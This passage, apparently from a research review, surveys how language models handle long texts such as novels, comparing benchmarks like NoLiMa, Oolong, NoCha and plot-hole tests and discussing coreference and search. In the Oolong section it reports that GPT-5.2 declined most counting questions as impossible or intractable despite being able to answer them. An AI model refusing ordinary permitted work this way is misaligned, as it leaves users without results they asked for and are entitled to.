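None of these results come from whole books. The French texts are about a tenth as long as a novel, which leaves less room for long gaps between mentions of a character. In the complete novels that Bourgois and Poibeau annotated, links of more than 12,000 tokens account for 0.25% of all mentions. That is more than the 0.16% that fall outside the winning system's view in the competition data, even though it excludes gaps between 3,072 and 12,000 tokens. In each of those novels, the system would have to start a new chain for a returning character dozens of times.

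## Large language models questioned about whole books

A question about a novel needs only a short answer, so it tests how well a language model reads, whereas coreference markup also tests how well the model copies text.

A model that loses track of Ruth Calder between chapter 2 and chapter 30 should get some questions about her wrong. It may also get them wrong because they are hard, so a low score on a whole book means little without something to compare it with.

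### Changing only the length

One useful test is to compare the model's answer when it has only the relevant chapter with its answer when it has the whole book, which resembles the split-input score for coreference. Another is to keep the question and the passage that answers it fixed while adding more and more unrelated text around them.

*NovelHopQA* (2025) includes the first kind of control. Each question draws on one to four paragraphs of a novel, and models answer it both when given 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of the book and when given only the relevant paragraphs.

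*Narrative World Model* (2026), which presents a memory system for writers of long fiction, found that models could answer almost all of its test questions when given the chapter containing the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one. When a standard search program picked the passages instead, both models scored 17.6%. Opus 4.8 may have had an advantage because it had vetted the benchmark, but Gemini had not vetted it. Neither test gave the models the whole book, so the results don't show how much accuracy they would lose by reading all of it.

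Adding unrelated text makes the input longer and also gives the model more to confuse with the answer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the two effects. In one test they replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and in another they masked it so that the model could attend only to the relevant part. Scores still fell as the input grew. Scores also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question, so failure to find the evidence does not fully explain the drop.

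### Finding a passage that uses different words

The simplest long-text test hides one sentence (the "needle") in a long document and asks about it. A model can often pass by looking for words that the question and the sentence share. But matching words won't find a character introduced as Ruth in a later passage that calls her only Mrs Voss.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, removed most of the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. In one example, the sentence places a character called Yuki next door to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks who has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is there. GPT-4o averaged 99.3% on such questions in texts of up to 1,000 tokens, but only 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens, about a third of a novel.

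The company Chroma objected that 72.4% of these questions need outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge as well as search. For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma wrote eight hidden sentences for each question, some worded much like the question and others not. It tested 18 models on texts of eight lengths, with the sentence in 11 positions. Performance fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the wording was less similar. The better models did well on the same sentences in short texts, so the sentences themselves were not too hard. The sentence's position made no notable difference.

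Another Chroma experiment is closer to the problem of two captains in one novel. The researchers asked models for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and added sentences about advice from a professor or a high school classmate. A single such sentence lowered scores, and the drop was larger in longer texts. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude models were more likely to reply that the text held no answer. The newest models in the report were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so its results describe models available in mid-2025.

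Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, reran part of NoLiMa in October 2026 with newer models. One hidden sentence mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. The table gives the percentage of such questions that each model answered correctly when it had to reply with the answer alone. Lengths are in characters, and a million characters is about 250,000 tokens, or more than two average novels.

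| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | Longest text tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 (500,000) |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 (1 million) |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 (1 million) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 50.0 (700,000) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.3 | 37.5 (1 million) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 (1 million) |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 62.5 | 50.0 | 25.0 (1 million) |

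The loss in score on longer texts has nearly disappeared for GPT-5, which got one of 16 questions wrong at a million characters. Gemini 3 Flash did no worse at that length than at the shortest, while its predecessor lost more than 60 points. GLM-5.2 still lost more than half its score.

GPT-4o's result is a reason for caution, because its score fell by 30 points in the original test but is the same at 500,000 characters as at 10,000 in the rerun. Banerjee and colleagues used only two groups of hidden sentences, one about a vegan and one about someone who can't have milk, and those may be easy. Each score is also based on 16 questions, so one answer changes it by 6.25 points. The rerun can detect a loss, since the Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 scores fell, but GPT-4o's flat scores weaken the evidence from GPT-5's nearly flat ones.

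Requiring an immediate answer also causes part of the loss. Banerjee and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for the answer and its line numbers with one that asked for brief reasoning first. Across all lengths, reasoning first raised GLM-5.2's score on these questions by 42.3 points. A model that fails at a million characters may therefore have found the line about the vegan without working out what it implies about the fish.

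### Combining facts spread through a text

Keeping track of a character is closer to adding up many facts than to finding one. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models combine many facts, using long lists of short items, such as text messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The model has to sort the items into categories described in the prompt, which is easy for any single item, and then answer a question about the whole list, for example which category is the most common or whether a category became more common after a certain date.

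The table gives average scores out of 100 on these lists.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 28.5 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 37.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 26.4 |

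Google's model lost less than half as much as its predecessor, and GPT-5 lost less than the earlier o3. But at 128,000 tokens, a little more than one novel, the best model still scored only 62.

Longer lists in this test have more items to count, whereas NoLiMa keeps the question the same as the text grows. The scoring adds to the effect of length. When the answer is a number, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count off by one scores 0.75 and a count off by ten scores 0.06. The text messages average 57 tokens each, so the shortest lists in the table have roughly 130 messages and the longest have more than 2,000. A model whose count is 1% too high would be off by about one in the short list and about 20 in the long one, so its score would fall from 0.75 to almost zero without any change in its reliability. Full-book coreference scores fall in the same way when a program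 loses track of Ruth at a constant rate.

Bertsch and colleagues tested whether errors in classifying individual items accumulated. They printed the correct category beside each item, so the model only had to find the relevant items and count them. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model, and the gains were not consistently larger on longer lists. The models therefore mostly classified individual items correctly and made their errors when combining them. This is the closest parallel in question answering to a coreference system that is accurate within every window but not over the whole book.

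Much of the loss comes from questions the models never answered. With 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room for its reasoning on 45% of the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and called many of the others impossible or intractable. It was right on 52.8% of those it tried, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and was right on 44.5%. GPT-5.2's low scores thus reflect its unwillingness to count more than a lack of ability.

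*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tests a later model, GPT-5.4, on the same kind of questions. The model scored 71.8 on texts of 10,000 tokens and 47.9 on texts of 320,000, while random guessing would have scored 22.6 and 16.1. On RULER, an older set of tests that mostly require a model to find planted items, it scored 95.4 at both lengths. Each length had only 30 Oolong questions, so the exact Oolong scores are uncertain, but the gap between the two tests is wide. GPT-5.4 finds items in a text three times as long as a novel about as well as in a short one, but it still adds them up badly.

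*Oolong* also includes questions about transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors tell a story by playing Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and a typical question asks how many there were or which kind was most common. When the input grew from one episode (about 55,000 tokens) to three (175,000), Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.7 to 54.1 and GPT-5's from 58.7 to 36.5. The text is harder than most novels because the conversation drifts in and out of character and players sometimes revise events afterwards. But a transcript names each speaker, which makes it much easier to tell who "I" is.

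### True and false claims about novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), usually called NoCha, tests models on whole novels. People who had read a recent novel wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed in a detail. The model received the whole book and judged each claim separately. It got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would earn 25%. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%.

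Some claims could be checked against a single sentence, while others required most of the book. The models did much better on the first kind, which could mean that they were good at finding passages and poor at combining them, but also that claims about a whole book are usually harder to judge. Even for someone holding the relevant pages, deciding whether Ruth ever forgave her brother takes more judgement than deciding whether she boarded on a Tuesday. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the distance between the facts from the effect of the question's difficulty. NoCha is also two years old, and the Oolong results suggest that current models would do better on the claims that need a single sentence than on the rest.

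Recent novels are useful for testing because a model may already know an older one. *NovelHopQA* uses 83 public-domain novels from Project Gutenberg, which are likely to have been in a model's training data. *SagaScale* (2026), another set of questions on full-length novels, measures this prior knowledge by also asking its questions without the book. Bertsch and colleagues did the same for *Critical Role*, giving three models the episode number but no transcript. The best run got 6 of 100 questions right, which they attributed to lucky guesses.

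### Contradictions in stories

A story contradicts itself if Ruth's brother drowns in chapter 5 and pours the wine in chapter 12, but a reader will only notice if they know that both passages are about the same man. A model that treats him as two people will miss the contradiction, while merging two captains into one will lead it to find false contradictions, such as a captain who is bald in one chapter and combs his hair in the next. Finding contradictions therefore depends more directly on keeping track of which character is which than answering most other questions about a book does.

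*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tests whether models notice inconsistencies by inserting plot holes into human-written stories and asking models whether each story has one. The leading models of early 2025 struggled however much reasoning they were allowed, and they did significantly worse on longer stories. This doesn't isolate the effect of length, because longer stories also contain more facts that might conflict. The study also predates GPT-5, so it can't show whether the drop on longer stories has since shrunk.

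In the same study, the plot-hole detector flagged plot holes at least 50% more often in model-written summaries than in the human originals, and at least twice as often in model-generated stories. The detector makes mistakes, and it might make more of them on machine-written prose, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a range of models write stories of up to tens of thousands of words, then used an automatic checker that must quote evidence for every contradiction it reports. Factual slips and errors of time were the most common, ahead of contradictions about what a character is like. Errors tended to appear around the middle of a story, whereas the end should be worst if models simply forgot the opening as they went on. This may be because the middle introduces the most new material while the ending mostly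 resolves it, though that is a guess. Errors were also more frequent where the model was less certain of its next word.

Longer stories can have fewer errors per page. *ConWriter* (2026) presents a system that keeps a record of the story and checks each new part against it. Its appendix reports that some models made fewer errors relative to length in stories four times as long. The paper explains that a small number of errors can be spread over more text if the writing stays coherent.

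A level error density is a better result than it may seem. A story four times as long has about four times as many facts, so about 16 times as many pairs of facts that could conflict. If every pair had the same chance of conflicting, there would be 16 times as many errors and the density would quadruple. A model whose density stays level must therefore be avoiding most of those conflicts.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* found that language models get worse at spotting contradictions as stories grow. If this holds for an automatic checker, it will miss more contradictions in long stories, and the measured density of contradictions there will be too low. To compare lengths fairly, researchers would need to plant a known number of contradictions in stories of each length and count how many the checker finds.

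### Answering by search

None of these tests requires a model to keep a single account of each character, because it can look up an answer when asked. Sandlund fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read a document in pieces and pass parts of the job to fresh copies of itself. No copy held more than 8,000 tokens at once. On the Oolong lists at 320,000 tokens, this system scored 47.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 47.9 when given the entire text.

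*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares two ways of using GPT-5 on long documents. The model scored 59.2% when given each document whole and 71.8% as a coding agent, which can write programs to go through the text. The documents ran up to 4 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 accepts at once, so the agent's lead comes partly from documents that GPT-5 could not have read whole. Still, a system that reads in pieces can evidently match or outperform one that reads everything.

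Search works badly, though, when passages do not name the people they are about. On the *Critical Role* transcripts, Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool, and it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. Banerjee and colleagues tested a search engine on questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles. Its top ten results included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions and all of them for 19%.

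They also tried questions about research papers that identified the paper only by an author or a few words of its title, which its paragraphs rarely mention. Adding the paper's title to every paragraph before the search raised the share of questions with all the evidence in the top ten results from 43.5% to 61.0%. The equivalent in a novel would be to write "Ruth Calder" beside every "she" that refers to her. Liu and colleagues used a program to do this, a task called coreference resolution, before giving documents to a question-answering system.

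Whether a question reveals a split or a merge depends on the information needed to answer it. If a system has split Ruth into 50 people, each with her name, it can find her profession in any one of them. The question "How many patients does Ruth treat?" would reveal the split, because the system would count only the patients listed under one of the 50. If the system had merged Ruth with her brother, both answers could be wrong. Most questions about novels require only one or two facts, so a system can score well on them despite many splits.

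Right answers can also rest on incomplete evidence. In one test, Banerjee and colleagues hid two sentences that the model needed to combine, and asked for the answer and the lines that supported it. Averaged over the models, 76.2% of the answers were right, but only 49.9% were right and cited both lines. Some models may have filled the gap from general knowledge. This is harmless for a question about vegans and fish, but less so for a question about Ruth, because a model would fill the gap with what surgeons in novels usually do.

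Question answering therefore tests fairly well whether a model can find and combine facts in a book, but only weakly tests whether it resolves references consistently. A more direct test could use novels with hand-made coreference chains and ask the model whether a mention from chapter 2 ("the new surgeon") and one from chapter 30 ("Mrs Voss") refer to the same person. Splits (wrong "no" answers) and merges (wrong "yes" answers) would be counted separately. Repeating each question with more or less of the unrelated text between the two chapters would isolate the effect of length.

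Asking a model about three mentions of characters, two at a time, would test whether its answers are consistent, which no single question can do. Suppose the model says that the new surgeon is Ruth and that Ruth is Mrs Voss, but denies that the new surgeon is Mrs Voss. These answers contradict each other, so we can tell without reference labels that at least one is wrong. The check could therefore use unannotated, little-known novels, where the model can't rely on memory. A model that searches the text afresh for each question could fail the check often even if it answers most questions correctly.
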